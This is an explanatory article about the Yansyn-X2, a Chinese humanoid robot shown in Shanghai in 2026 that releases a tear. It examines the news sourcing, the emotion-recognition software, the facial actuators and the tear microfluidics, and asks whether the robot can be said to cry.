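# The humanoid robot that sheds tears, shown in Shanghai in September 2026

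## What was shown in Shanghai

The Yansyn-X2 is a lifelike humanoid robot from Yanxi Technology, a company in Ningbo, China. The company showed it in Shanghai in September 2026 at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, a yearly technology conference with a large exhibition. The robot has a silicone face and can gesture with its arms, but it cannot walk. It can release a drop of liquid at the eye that looks like a tear.

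### The demonstration

According to PCWPlus' *Túlléptünk egy újabb határt* ("We have crossed another line"), someone asked the robot whether it could cry, and a few seconds later its face took on a sad expression and a single tear appeared in its eye. The article, published on a Hungarian technology site on 28 September 2026, is the fullest description of the event. In a shorter report published the same day on the Arabic-language site Mansheet, *روبوت صيني Yansyn-X2 يذرف الدموع بتقنية ذكاء اصطناعي متقدمة*, مصري (2026) wrote that the robot shed the tear at the request of someone present, and that the drop moved down its cheek.

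Neither report identifies the person who asked, or gives the day or the exact words. A rehearsed question from a company engineer would be a much weaker test than a question from a stranger, and the published accounts are consistent with either. The reports describe only one exchange, and neither covers what happens when someone asks again or talks about something sad without mentioning crying.

Apart from shedding tears, the robot has modest abilities. According to PCWPlus, it can turn its head, follow people with its eyes and gesture with its arms. مصري calls it a stationary model. Both reports describe a three-stage system in which software assesses the conversation, machinery under the skin moves the face and a small fluid system supplies the tear.

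PCWPlus places the robot in affective computing, the design of machines that recognise, respond to or imitate human emotion. According to the article, the goal is for machines to respond convincingly to people's emotions, which does not require the robot to feel anything.

### Bionic robots and their faces

The Chinese robotics trade usually calls such a machine a "bionic robot" (仿生机器人), its term for humanoid robots with realistic skin and a moving face. The Chinese word for "bionic" means "imitating life", whereas the English word tends to suggest a living body with mechanical parts. Many companies were making bionic robots well before the Shanghai conference. In *真像人啊！仿生机器人批量“上岗”*, 沈 (2026) found that they drew the biggest crowds in the hall at a robotics fair in August 2026. One had silicone skin that its maker heats to between 32 and 36 °C, about the surface temperature of a human body.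 Another, the Xialan R03, has 40 degrees of freedom in its face and can make more than 30 compound expressions.

A degree of freedom is one independent direction in which a part of a robot can move. An eyelid that only opens and closes has one, and an eyeball that turns both sideways and up and down has two. Actuators are the motors or other devices that each move one part of the robot. For example, Emo, a robot face from research at Columbia University, has 26 actuators under its silicone skin that pull separately on the eyes, eyebrows, corners of the mouth and other points (周, 2026, *一款靠脸吃饭的机器人，让雷军连投两轮*).

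Makers of bionic robots like to advertise these counts, but neither PCWPlus nor مصري gives one for the Yansyn-X2. Its face therefore cannot be compared in mechanical detail with the Xialan R03's or Emo's.

### The company

Yanxi's full Chinese name is 宁波演犀科技有限公司 (Ningbo Yanxi Technology Co., Ltd.), and the robot's Chinese name is 犀睿 (Xirui). Both names appear in 今日热点网's *演犀科技完成新一轮融资，子里资本任孵化方及财务顾问* (2026), an announcement of 8 October that the company had completed a new round of funding. The announcement is a reasonable source for these names but a poor one for the company's achievements, because it is promotional. Much of it praises Zili Capital, the investor that helped set up the company in Ningbo and advised it on the round, and it ends with a disclaimer that readers should not trade on its contents. It also gives almost no mechanical specifications for the Yansyn-X2, though it criticises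 the rest of the industry for piling them up.

It does include a statement from Zhang Kai (张凯), Yanxi's founder and chief executive, who explains that the company developed its own microfluidic system because the whole unit had to be about the size of a thumb. Microfluidics means handling very small volumes of liquid through fine channels.

Yanxi's ordinary business was easier to see in Ningbo, its home city, at the Smart City and Intelligent Economy Expo, which opened on 11 September while the Shanghai conference was still running. 宁波日报's *“人工智能＋”的“加减法”* (2026) described Yanxi's exhibit there as a bionic traffic policeman that blinked, turned its head and made hand signals. Qi Yongqiang (祁永强), a manager at the company, told the newspaper that this was the first unit off the line and that it could recognise traffic lights, admonish jaywalkers and give directions. Qi added that Yanxi builds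 robots to order and had already supplied guide robots to shopping centres and theme parks in Ningbo.

The company sells machines that greet and direct people, and the tear is an addition to that work. The newspaper's report does not mention the Yansyn-X2, although according to the funding announcement the robot also appeared at the Ningbo fair.

### The conference and its other robots

The Shanghai exhibition opened on 9 September 2026 at the Huangpu World Expo Park, with over 300 companies on 15,000 square metres, according to Yicai Global's *New AI Economy Comes to Life at 2026 Inclusion Conference in Shanghai* (2026). It ran until 12 September. 界面新闻's *2026外滩大会开幕，看AI从对话框走进真实生活* (2026) noted that it was larger than the year before. The event has its roots in finance, and the Shanghai government's *Inclusion·Conference spotlights AI, next-generation tech* (2025) called it one of Asia's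 most influential summits on financial technology. But by 2025 the technology exhibition had become the main attraction, and that year's conference recorded 61,000 attendances, according to 金 (2025).

Most of the robots that Yicai Global picked out in 2026 did practical work. One sorted medicines in pharmacy aisles as narrow as 80 centimetres, another folded laundry, and a third made coffee. None of the six photographs in Yicai Global's report shows the crying robot.

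Two other machines are easy to confuse with the Yansyn-X2. One of them, Elf Xuan, was in the same exhibition. Xinhua's *Hyper-lifelike humanoid robot sings at Shanghai tech conference* (2026) shows this very realistic robot performing as a singer, but does not describe it as crying.

The other is the Lingxi X2 from the Shanghai company AgiBot, which has a similar name. Both robots are called X2, and the Chinese names Lingxi (灵犀) and Yanxi (演犀) share a character. The machines have little in common. AgiBot's robot has two working legs and 28 degrees of freedom, weighs 33.8 kilograms and can walk, run and ride a bicycle, according to TechNode's *AgiBot unveils Lingxi X2, an advanced humanoid robot with multimodal intelligence* (2025). A search for an "emotional" X2 may well still find it, because AgiBot's founder, Peng Zhihui, spoke of a leap in "emotional technology" when presenting it, according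 to SHIO's *Shanghai-developed robot rides into the future* (2025).

### The spectators who wiped the tears

On 13 September, the day after the conference closed, the official media account of Huangpu, the Shanghai district that hosted it, published *用10个动人瞬间，和2026外滩大会说再见* (上海黄浦, 2026). The article is a farewell to the event in ten "moving moments", with photographs. In the eighth, a bionic robot on the exhibition floor sheds tears and laughing spectators wipe them away. The article returns to the scene in its last lines, remarking that the tear may have been an imitation but the hand that reached out was real.

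The account names neither the robot nor its maker, but the robot was very probably the Yansyn-X2. The funding announcement places the Yansyn-X2 at the conference and describes it as a robot that sheds tears, and the coverage by Yicai Global and Xinhua mentions no other machine there that does. This is still an inference, because the exhibition had more than one bionic robot. In another scene in the same farewell piece, an unnamed bionic robot poses beside an internet celebrity made up to look like a robot.

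If the robot was the Yansyn-X2, the scene adds to the reports of the demonstration by showing that members of the public stood close enough to touch its face and that the liquid could be wiped off. The scene is weaker evidence of how the public felt about the robot, because the description came from the conference's own account on the messaging service WeChat. The organiser was choosing ten heart-warming moments and had no reason to include people who found the robot unpleasant.

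### Who reported what

Coverage in English came two weeks later, when the American technology site Engadget published a short article, *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* (Vătu, 2026), on 27 September. Other outlets followed within a day.

| Date in 2026 | Report | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | 上海黄浦 | The conference's own WeChat account; no robot named |
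| 27 September | Vătu, Engadget | "Other Media", according to the page's own tags |
| 28 September | PCWPlus | Engadget, which the article credits |
| 28 September | مصري, Mansheet | No source named; the page embeds a post from X |
| 8 October | 今日热点网 | Promotional text with a quotation from Zhang Kai |

The sourcing is weak. PCWPlus relied on Engadget, which took the idea from elsewhere, so the two are not independent sources. مصري's report is so similar to PCWPlus's Hungarian one, including the plans for artificial muscles in a later model, that they probably share a source. It also adds details, such as the company's base in Ningbo. Neither report indicates that its writer was in the hall. Only the organiser's text clearly came from people at the event, and it does not name the robot.

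It is unclear who filmed the original video or whether the question to the robot was part of a scheduled presentation. A complete recording would settle questions that the written reports cannot, such as how long the robot took to respond and whether anyone was operating it.

The origin of the claim that this was the world's first robot of its kind is also unclear. PCWPlus does not make the claim, and مصري only calls the ability unique. It appears in the funding announcement of 8 October, which describes the Yansyn-X2 as the first bionic robot in the world able to shed tears in emotional interaction. Yanxi may have used the phrase earlier, at its stand or online. Such claims are common at this conference. 金 reported that visitors in 2025 were welcomed by a robot called Xiaonuo, billed as the world's first highly bionic robot with more than 30 degrees of freedom.

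The only figure for how much attention the robot attracted comes from the same announcement. According to 今日热点网, the robot drew more than 200 million "exposures" online after its appearances in Shanghai and Ningbo. An exposure normally means one display of an item on a screen, so one person can account for dozens, and the announcement gives no source or method for the count. Articles in English, Hungarian and Arabic within two days show that the story spread, but they do not come close to confirming the number.

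It is also unclear what the robot is supposed to do. Vătu's headline describes a robot that can "cry on command", but the summary beneath it describes one that cries "when it's involved in an emotional conversation". To cry on command, a machine only needs to recognise a request and run a fixed sequence of movements. Crying at the right point in an emotional conversation is much harder, because the software has to detect sadness in talk that may never mention tears, then judge whether crying would be appropriate.

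PCWPlus and مصري both describe the exchange in Shanghai as beginning with a direct request or a question about crying, so it is evidence of crying on command. Neither report describes the robot shedding a tear unasked after someone told it something sad.

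## How the robot turns a conversation into a tear

*Humanoidni robot koji plače na zapovijed budi nelagodu* (2026), an article on the Croatian technology site Bug.hr, gives the fullest description of the Yansyn-X2's three stages (software, face and tear). This article and the one from PCWPlus both draw on Engadget, and neither cites a data sheet, a patent or a test of the robot.

People in the hall could see the robot's face move and a drop appear, which are the second and third stages. They could not tell whether a program had analysed the conversation, which is the first stage, because the face would look just as sad if an engineer had pressed a button. The account of the software therefore rests entirely on claims repeated in the reports. Most of the description below of how each stage works is based on similar machines.

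### Software that judges the conversation

According to Bug.hr, an algorithm analyses the context of the conversation and the speaker's tone of voice to decide when an emotional reaction is appropriate. When it detects sad or empathetic language, it sends a signal to the parts under the face. مصري also lists tone of voice. PCWPlus mentions only the tone and content of the conversation, which a program could judge from a transcript. None of the three describes the robot reading emotions from people's faces, identifies the AI model, or explains whether the model runs on the robot or on a remote server.

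The steps are probably similar to those in other talking robots. A microphone picks up the speech, and a speech-recognition program turns it into text. A second program may measure the pitch, loudness and speed of the voice, which the text leaves out. A classifier, a program that sorts input into categories, then scores each emotion on a list. For "My dog died last week", spoken slowly and quietly, it might give sadness 0.9 and every other emotion close to zero. If the highest score passes a set threshold, the program labels the remark with that emotion.

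The label describes the speaker's emotion, so the system still has to select the robot's response. A simple system uses a table of rules, such as one that makes the robot lower its eyebrows and offer sympathy when the speaker is sad. Crying is another possible response, but often a poor one, since a grieving visitor may prefer a calm face.

A large language model can do both jobs at once. An early example is the android Alter3. In *From Text to Motion* (2023), researchers gave GPT-4 a line of conversation and asked it for a matching facial expression, followed by a few simple movements that the robot could make. For a sample line about driving to Hokkaido to find inspiration for art, the answer began with a wide-eyed look of thrill and anticipation, then had the robot lean forward and raise both hands. The model described the expression and movements in its own words instead of choosing from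 a fixed list of emotions, and further software turned the description into motor commands.

Running such a system in public no longer takes much equipment. *Conversations with Andrea* (2025) describes an android that used ChatGPT 3.5 to talk with museum visitors without a human operator. The rest of its software ran on one small computer in a travel bag beside the robot. Visitors had to press a button on the table to speak, so the robot did not need to work out who was addressing it. That task is harder in a noisy exhibition hall, and the reports from Shanghai do not mention how the Yansyn-X2 handled it.

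Chinese makers of bionic robots advertise similar systems. 沈, whose trade-fair report described the Xialan R03's face, also wrote that its software has two channels. The fast one controls gaze and expression within milliseconds, while the slow one answers factual questions and analyzes emotion in more depth. The maker of DeepTouch, the robot with heated skin, told the same reporter that its software follows the meaning of a conversation and picks up emotional changes in the voice. Both descriptions come from the companies.

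The slower kind of analysis would be fast enough to trigger a tear. In Shanghai, a few seconds passed between the question and the robot's sad face, long enough for a language model to process a sentence. But a programmer could have built the same pause into a fixed routine, so the delay does not show which kind of system was running.

A third way to get an emotion label is to read it from a person's face. *Researchers break robot 'emotional barrier'* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that engineers in Wuhan built a robotic system that identifies emotions in human faces and mimics them. The Yansyn-X2 can follow people with its eyes, so it probably has a camera or some other sensor for locating them, but locating people is much simpler than reading their emotions. *解码ROBOT⑫* (陈, 2026) describes another silicone-skinned robot, at a trade fair in September 2026, that met visitors' eyes and blinked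 at them but could not answer when one visitor asked whether it could talk with her.

### How reliably software detects sadness

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, is the best-known warning about reading emotions from faces. It examined the common assumption that each emotion has its own facial expression, from which a careful observer can identify the emotion. People do scowl when angry and frown when sad more often than chance would predict. But in the studies reviewed, people scowled in fewer than a third of the cases in which they were angry. They also scowl when concentrating or when they have a stomach ache. A program can therefore measure a frown accurately and still be wrong about the person's mood.

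The missing information is in the situation, so better cameras do not solve this. Language models have an advantage because they can take in what someone has been talking about. Their results on written tests have improved quickly. In 2024, models scored well below people on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding. A year later, leading models beat people on five tests of emotional intelligence in a study by Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, cited in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025). The models averaged 81%, against 56% for the people who had taken the tests when psychologists first validated them.

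Those tests mostly present a short written scene and a list of answers. Someone has already picked out the relevant facts, which a robot in a noisy hall has to do for itself.

*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) compared several models' ratings of the emotional content of words and pictures with people's ratings. GPT-4o's ratings were close to the human ones, with a correlation of 0.9 or higher on many of the scales, where 1 would be a perfect match. Agreement was best for happiness and weaker for arousal, meaning how strongly something stirs people up. For a crying robot, the strength of an emotion matters as much as its type, because a missed train and a death in the family are both sad, but only the death normally calls for tears.

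The hardest test of the group is FACET, which Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, built from 480 items written by experts, each in Chinese and English. Some items ask for an emotion that the speaker shows openly and others for one that the speaker holds back. The researchers ran nine leading models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. These were the best scores:

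| Task | Best score in Chinese | Best score in English |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an openly shown emotion | 67% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 60% (GPT-5) |
| Recognising a hidden emotion | 58% (GPT-5) | 38% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Every model did worse on hidden emotions than on openly expressed ones. In one item, a senior employee calls a younger colleague's proposal immature without offering any suggestions, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models interpreted the reply as a sign of hurt feelings, but the correct answer was dislike or dissatisfaction. A robot that made this mistake would respond to someone's irritation with sympathy.

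Several models also made the opposite error. When a user complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday, these models rated the person's psychological risk too high because they reacted to isolated negative phrases. A robot that made the same error might cry over an ordinary complaint.

Lv and colleagues also compared the models' replies in open conversation. GPT-5, which was among the best at recognising emotions, came last of the nine in Chinese conversation, partly because it tended to offer lists of solutions. Kimi K2 came second despite much lower recognition scores. Recognising sadness and responding well to it are evidently separate skills, and a robot that cries at the right moment needs both. Newer models may do better at either. The model inside the Yansyn-X2 is unknown, so these scores cannot be applied to it directly.

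Even a good detector would produce many misplaced tears, because moments that call for crying are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot hears 100 remarks in a day, that 5 of them call for crying, and that its software classifies 90% of each kind correctly. On average, the robot would cry at 4.5 of those 5 remarks and at 9.5 of the other 95, so about two thirds of its tears would be mistakes. Raising the threshold for crying would reduce the false alarms, but the robot would also miss more of the moments that call for it.

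### Moving a silicone face

Once the software has chosen sadness, the robot has to show it on its face. PCWPlus describes "bionic" machinery under a face of medical-grade silicone. This machinery probably uses conventional servomotors, since the same article contrasts them with the muscles planned for a later model. A servomotor is a small motor with a position sensor and a control circuit, which let it turn to a given angle and hold it.

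A sad look needs only a few movements. The inner ends of the eyebrows rise and draw together, the upper eyelids droop and the corners of the mouth go down. In a robot, the mechanism attaches to the back of the silicone skin at each of these places. When a motor pulls an attachment point, the skin around it follows.

*Morpheus* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) details the arrangement in a research face of the same name, built at Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions. The lips have eight control points, one at each corner and three along each lip. A linkage of rigid bars moves each corner over a wide range, upwards for joy and downwards for sadness or anger. Each eyebrow has two moving points, one at the inner end and one at the peak. Because the mouth corners go down in both sadness and anger, the difference between the two shows largely in the eyebrows.

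Morpheus has 33 actuators. Sixteen move the mouth, six the eyes, four the eyebrows and three the neck, all through rigid linkages. The other four pull on strings, called tendons, attached to the nose and cheeks. Linkages are precise but too bulky to fit there. Tendons take up little space and can run around corners, but they can only pull, so something else has to draw the skin back, such as a spring, a second tendon or the stretch of the silicone.

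Silicone makes all of this harder. The skin is one continuous sheet, so pulling down a mouth corner also drags the cheek and changes the lower lip. The first few millimetres of motor travel may only take up slack, while the next few move the surface a lot. The soft material can also settle in a slightly different place each time, depending on its previous position. Zhang and colleagues call the relationship between motor actions and expressions non-linear and often unpredictable, especially where a mechanism meets soft tissue. They consider a face with skin and tendons too complex to model in full.

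A newer commercial robot, Xiaowei, relies much more on tendons to move its face, using direct electric drive for only some of the movement. 崔 (2026), in *光锥交互发布仿生情感机器人“小唯”*, reported on its launch by the Beijing company 光锥交互 (Guangzhui Jiaohu) on 21 November 2026. Xiaowei's upper body has 84 degrees of freedom: 37 in the face, 3 in the neck and 44 in the arms and hands. The edges of its lips can push forward, turn outwards and draw in. The company presents this as necessary for a convincing "O", in which the mouth has to look round from the front and stick out slightly from the side.

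Xiaowei's skin can also sense touch, which makes it harder to build because the electrodes inside the silicone have to stretch and spring back with every expression. At the launch, the company's founder, Liu Zikang, touched the robot's cheek, and a screen showed where the skin had detected the touch. The reports on the Yansyn-X2 don't mention a sense of touch, so there is no reason to think it would detect a spectator wiping its tears.

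Some androids use compressed air. The museum robot in *Conversations with Andrea* has 52 pneumatic actuators for its face and upper body and needs an air supply at seven bar, about seven times atmospheric pressure.

| Robot | Published count | What moves the face | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emo | 26 actuators | Rigid linkages | Zhang and colleagues |
| Morpheus | 33 actuators, including 3 for the neck | Mostly rigid linkages, with tendons for the nose and cheeks | Zhang and colleagues |
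| Xiaowei | 37 degrees of freedom in the face | Mostly tendons | 崔 |
| Xialan R03 | 40 degrees of freedom in the face | Not stated | 沈 |
| Andrea | 52 actuators for the face and upper body | Compressed air | *Conversations with Andrea* |
| Yansyn-X2 | None | Servomotors, by implication | PCWPlus |

These counts are a poor way to rank faces by realism. Actuators and degrees of freedom are different measures, because two opposed tendons may share one degree of freedom, and some counts include the neck or arms. For a single sad expression, the total matters less than where the actuators attach. A face with 20 well-placed actuators could look sadder than one with 40 used mostly for speech.

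### Faces that learn to move themselves

Engineers traditionally program a robot's sad face by hand. They adjust each motor until the face looks right, save the positions and repeat this for every expression. Zhang and colleagues criticise this method because it gives a limited set of static expressions and poor transitions between them. Their alternative is to let the robot learn how its own face responds.

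The system first sends random positions to the motors and records where a set of landmarks on the face, such as the mouth corners and eyebrows, ends up. From many such pairs, a neural network learns to predict the landmarks from the motor positions. The researchers then keep the trained network fixed and search for the motor positions that bring the predicted landmarks as close as possible to those of a target face. The program starts from a guess, calculates which small change in each motor position would reduce the error, and repeats this step until the error stops shrinking.

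A second network produces the target from speech. It separates what the speaker is saying from the emotion in the voice, then produces 33 numbers for each moment. Each number sets the strength of one basic facial movement on a virtual face, such as a raised eyebrow or a lowered mouth corner. The same sentence can therefore produce a happy, fearful, disgusted or angry face, which changes throughout the sentence.

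*Human-robot facial coexpression* (2024) describes how Yuhang Hu and colleagues trained Emo, a Columbia University robot face, to time its expressions to a person's. They first had Emo make random expressions in front of a camera, so that it learned which commands produced which expressions. They then trained a second network on videos of people to recognise the small changes that come just before a full expression. Emo could predict a smile about 0.84 seconds before the person smiled, which gave its motors time to produce one at the same moment, whereas a robot that waits for the smile before copying it looks slightly late.

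In January 2026 the Columbia group reported a robot that had learned to move its lips in time with speech and song. It first watched its own reflection while making random faces, then studied videos of people talking and singing. It still had trouble closing its lips firmly for "B" and puckering them for "W", which are problems with the soft material as much as with the software.

A set of saved motor positions would have been enough for the demonstration in Shanghai, because the robot only had to reach one sad expression and hold it while a drop formed. Learned control would matter more if the robot had to cry while talking, because its lips would have to form words while its mouth corners stayed down. The published accounts do not describe it talking while crying.

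### What "bionic muscles" could change

According to PCWPlus, Yanxi says its next generation may use bionic muscles instead of servomotors to make expressions finer and more natural. Bug.hr expects smoother and more varied changes of expression. Neither gives a date or explains what the muscles would be.

In robotics, an artificial muscle is usually a soft material or structure that shortens, bends or swells when it receives electricity, heat or pressure. It could lie flat beneath the robot's skin and pull on an area of it, much as a facial muscle does. A servomotor, by contrast, needs room behind the face and a bar or string to carry its movement to a single point. It may also whirr audibly, which would spoil a quiet moment.

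A good enough material is hard to find. *Scientists created artificial, life-like muscles for humanoid robots* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a soft muscle from the University of Pennsylvania, modelled on the small muscles of human eyes and fingers. The engineers used it to hold the gaze of a pair of robotic eyes and to make a robotic hand strike piano keys with varying force. Shu Yang, one of the engineers, explained that robotic muscles need to be both strong and flexible, and that few materials are both. The muscles also have to survive repeated use, which for a robot at an exhibition could mean making hundreds of sad faces a day.

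The Pennsylvania work has no known connection with Yanxi. It shows that researchers are developing soft muscles for small, precise movements, and that a working pair of eyes was still new enough to publish in a scientific paper in late 2026. Yanxi's plan is plausible, but it doesn't explain how the robot in Shanghai worked.

### Making a single tear

The last stage sets the Yansyn-X2 apart from most bionic robots. Bug.hr describes it as a separate microfluidic system that releases tears at the corners of the eyes. مصري adds, without giving a source, that a small pump and fine tubes control the flow and speed of the liquid. The composition of the liquid is unknown.

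A system of this kind needs at least a reservoir to hold the liquid, a pump to push out a measured amount, a narrow channel to carry it to the eye, and an outlet hidden at the edge of the eyelid. A valve may close the channel between tears.

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Yanxi. Take a drop with a radius of 1.5 mm. If it is roughly a sphere, its volume is:

4/3 × π × (1.5 mm)³ ≈ 14 cubic millimetres, or 14 microlitres

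The thumb-sized unit that Zhang Kai described is believable, based on a rough calculation. To release the drop over 3 seconds, the pump has to deliver about 4.7 microlitres (millionths of a litre) a second. A reservoir of 5 millilitres, about a teaspoon, would hold roughly 350 such drops. At one tear every two minutes, the robot would use 240 in an eight-hour day, so one filling would be enough. A thumb-sized cylinder 2 cm across and 6 cm long has a volume of about 19 millilitres, which leaves room for the reservoir, a pump and a valve.

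Producing so little liquid is easy, but timing it takes more care. A channel 5 cm long and half a millimetre wide inside would hold almost 10 microlitres, about two thirds of a tear. If the liquid had dried up or drawn back since the last demonstration, the pump would run for about 2 seconds before anything reached the eye. The designer therefore has to keep the channel full or run the pump briefly beforehand. The tear also has to follow the expression, because on a cheerful face it would look like a leak.

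Surface tension, the pull that holds a liquid's surface together, keeps the drop attached to the skin around its edge while its weight pulls it down. A drop twice as wide is eight times as heavy but is held only about twice as strongly, so a drop stays at the eye while it is small and runs once it is large enough.

A 14-microlitre drop of water is near the boundary between sticking to the skin and sliding down it. It weighs about 0.14 millinewtons. Surface tension multiplied by the drop's 3 mm width is about 0.22 millinewtons, but on real silicone only part of that resists sliding. The drop might hang at the eyelid for a moment and then slide, which would look convincing, but dust, make-up or the track of an earlier tear could change the result. Accounts of the demonstration are consistent with either outcome. PCWPlus describes the tear as both appearing in the eye and rolling down the face,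 and مصري describes it moving down the cheek. To make the drop run every time, a designer could make it larger, add something to the water that lowers its surface tension, or mould a faint groove into the skin.

Surface tension also helps prevent leaks. To leave an outlet half a millimetre wide, water has to bulge into a tiny dome, and surface tension resists this with a pressure equal to that of a column of water about 6 cm high. If the reservoir is less than about 6 cm above the eye, the liquid should stay in by itself, at least while the surrounding skin is dry. Once the skin is wet, the liquid can spread instead of bulging, which weakens the barrier, so a robot that has just cried is more likely to drip. This is a good reason to add a valve or to reverse the pump slightly after each tear. Leaks inside the head would be worse, because the fluid unit shares that space with motors and wiring.

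### Crying on request and crying unprompted

A stored sequence triggered by a question about crying would have been enough to produce the scene in Shanghai. The robot might lower its eyes after half a second, form a sad face over the next second, run the pump for three seconds, hold still while the drop falls, and then return to a neutral expression. An engineer could tune each delay by watching the result.

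Robots with routines of this sort are already on sale. 快科技's *9.9万起！蔡明同款仿生机器人亮相* (2026) describes a bionic robot from 松延动力 (Songyan Dongli) that acts cute or blows a kiss on a spoken command. The basic version costs about 99,000 yuan, and a version with a more flexible face costs over 130,000. Adding a tear to such a robot would take a fluid system and one more stored routine.

Bug.hr says a "demonstrator" asks the robot to shed a tear in the video, whereas مصري mentions only someone present. A company demonstrator would know which wording worked, which makes a prepared exchange more likely. However, Bug.hr describes the software as doing more than running a fixed routine.

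To cry unprompted, the robot would have to listen all the time, track who is speaking, and distinguish a visitor's own grief from a film plot, a song lyric or a joke. It would then have to decide whether the visitor would welcome tears, and remember if it had cried a minute earlier. The face and pump could be the same in both designs, because all of the extra difficulty is in the software.

A design in between may be the most likely for a robot built in 2026. The programmer gives a language model a short list of actions, such as "smile", "nod" and "cry", and lets it choose among them as it talks. The crying would still be a stored routine, but the model could start it after a direct request or a sad story. Such a system is fairly easy to build. Whether it cries at the right times depends on the abilities that FACET measures, and it would be prone to the same mistakes.

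Two tests would help tell these designs apart. A visitor could describe a bereavement without mentioning tears, and then say cheerfully, "I laughed until I cried." A robot that responds only to the word "cry" would shed tears at the second remark but not the first.

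## What counts as crying

Even if a robot passed both tests, people could still disagree about whether it had cried. They would disagree partly about the robot and partly about the word "crying", which covers a cook chopping an onion as well as a mourner at a funeral.

### Human tears

Human eyes produce three kinds of tears. Basal tears are the thin, constant film that keeps the eye moist. Reflex tears wash out irritants such as smoke or grit. Emotional tears come with strong emotions such as grief or joy, and *Non-targeted Metabolomics Analysis Reveals Distinct Metabolic Profiles* points out that they do nothing for the eye itself.

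Reflex and emotional tears differ mainly in how they start. A reflex tear starts with nerve endings on the surface of the eye, while an emotional tear starts in the brain. The brain's signal reaches the tear glands through the parasympathetic nervous system, the branch of the involuntary nervous system that *Emotional expressions beyond facial muscle actions* identifies as responsible for tears. Hormones also play a part, according to *Targeted Metabolomic Profiling of Emotional and Reflex Tears*.

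Newborns wail when separated from their mothers, but emotional tearing develops later. When a newborn does shed visible tears, it is because the muscle around the eye contracts hard during the wailing and stimulates the sensitive nerves of the cornea. Although the baby is upset, these tears are closer to those caused by onions than to emotional tears.

According to *Is crying a self-soothing behavior?*, adults mostly cry over separation, loss and helplessness, or when a strong emotion, good or bad, overwhelms them. *Holding Back the Tears* cites earlier research with a longer list of causes, including anger, physical reactions and the wish to manipulate other people.

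Charles Darwin thought emotional tears had no purpose. *The social impact of emotional tears* quotes him comparing them in 1872 to the tears that follow a blow to the eye. Later researchers have proposed two main functions, relief for the person crying and communication with others. The evidence for relief is scarce and mixed, and *Holding Back the Tears* cites an argument that comfort from other people explains all of the benefit. As communication, tears signal a need for help and make a sad face easier to recognise, according to research described in *How Our Gaze Reacts to Another Person’s Tears?*.

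A drop on the robot's silicone cheek can work as a signal, because someone only has to see it, but it cannot bring relief unless the robot has some distress.

### Three meanings of the word

People use "crying" for at least three things, and the robot's case looks different under each:

- **Outward crying:** liquid leaves the eye and the face looks sad.
- **Triggered crying:** something sad sets off the tears.
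- **Felt crying:** a feeling, such as grief, causes the tears.

The scientific paper *Is crying a self-soothing behavior?* defines crying as the shedding of tears from the lacrimal apparatus (the tear glands and ducts) without any irritation of the eye, often with changes in the face and voice. This excludes tears caused by cutting onions and, read literally, it also excludes every robot, since robots have no tear glands.

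Whether something counts as crying depends on what triggers the tears, not on the anatomy that delivers them or the chemistry of the liquid. Suppose a surgeon replaced a patient's damaged tear glands with a small pump that responded to the same nerves. If the patient then wept at a funeral, hardly anyone would call the tears fake. But a doll filled with real human tears would not be crying if they leaked from its eyes.

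| Case | Outward crying | Triggered crying | Felt crying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person chopping onions | Tears, but no sad expression | No | No |
| Actor remembering a loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actor using a menthol stick | Yes | No | No |
| Patient with pseudobulbar affect | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Doll that leaks water | Only if its face looks sad | No | No |
| Robot asked to cry | Yes | No | No evidence |
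| Robot told a sad story | Yes | Yes, if the software works as described | No evidence |

The actor has two rows because "weeping on cue" covers two techniques. Some actors put menthol near their eyes to produce reflex tears, then make a sad face. Others think about a real loss until they grieve over it. The two may look the same on camera, but only the second kind of actor is crying in the felt sense.

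Pseudobulbar affect is a neurological condition that causes sudden, uncontrollable fits of crying or laughing. It can follow a stroke or brain injury, or accompany diseases such as multiple sclerosis. A patient may sob for a minute after a mildly touching remark, or with no trigger at all, and report feeling no sadness, or far less than the sobbing suggests. The tears are real and the expression is convincing, so crying does not prove sadness even in a person, and it is weaker evidence in a robot.

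### Crying on request and in conversation

Vătu's headline and summary describe the two cases in the last rows of the table. If the robot sheds a tear when someone asks whether it can cry, that is outward crying but not triggered crying, because the question is not sad. This case resembles that of the actor with the menthol stick.

Crying on request can still be felt. When a director tells an actor to cry, the actor can think of a dead parent and weep from grief. The published descriptions of the Yansyn-X2 include nothing that plays the role of that grief between the request and the pump.

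Suppose a visitor tells the robot that her dog has died, and the software classifies the remark as sad and releases a tear. This would be triggered crying, and it would be respectable engineering, given how often software misjudges emotion. A friend who heard the same news might cry because they came to share some of the visitor's sadness. But a response doesn't require feeling, as when a sprinkler reacts to smoke, so the robot's tear would show only that it had responded to something sad.

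### The argument that the robot does not cry emotionally

The case against emotional crying has three premises:

1. An emotion causes emotional crying.
2. A command, or software that labels a conversation as sad, causes the robot's tear.
3. Neither a command nor a label is an emotion.

If all three premises are true, the robot does not cry emotionally. But a director's command is not an emotion either, and the actor's tears may still be emotional because the command causes them through grief. Premise 2 therefore has to mean that the command or label produces the robot's tear with no emotion in between.

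The argument is about emotion, not conscious feeling. In people the two usually occur together, but some theorists think a machine could have an emotion without consciously feeling anything. On their view, a robot could one day cry from emotion without feeling it.

Premise 1 covers only emotional crying, so pseudobulbar affect, in which patients cry without the matching emotion, is not a counterexample. Doctors consider the condition a disorder because the usual link between emotion and tears has failed.

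A better objection is that the premise gets the order of emotion and expression wrong. The psychologist William James argued in the 1880s that people feel sorry because they cry, not the reverse. Nautilus reports a modern version of the idea, that smiling makes people happier and that people with facial muscles immobilised by Botox show less empathy. If making an expression can produce an emotion, perhaps a robot that makes a sad face has taken the first step towards sadness.

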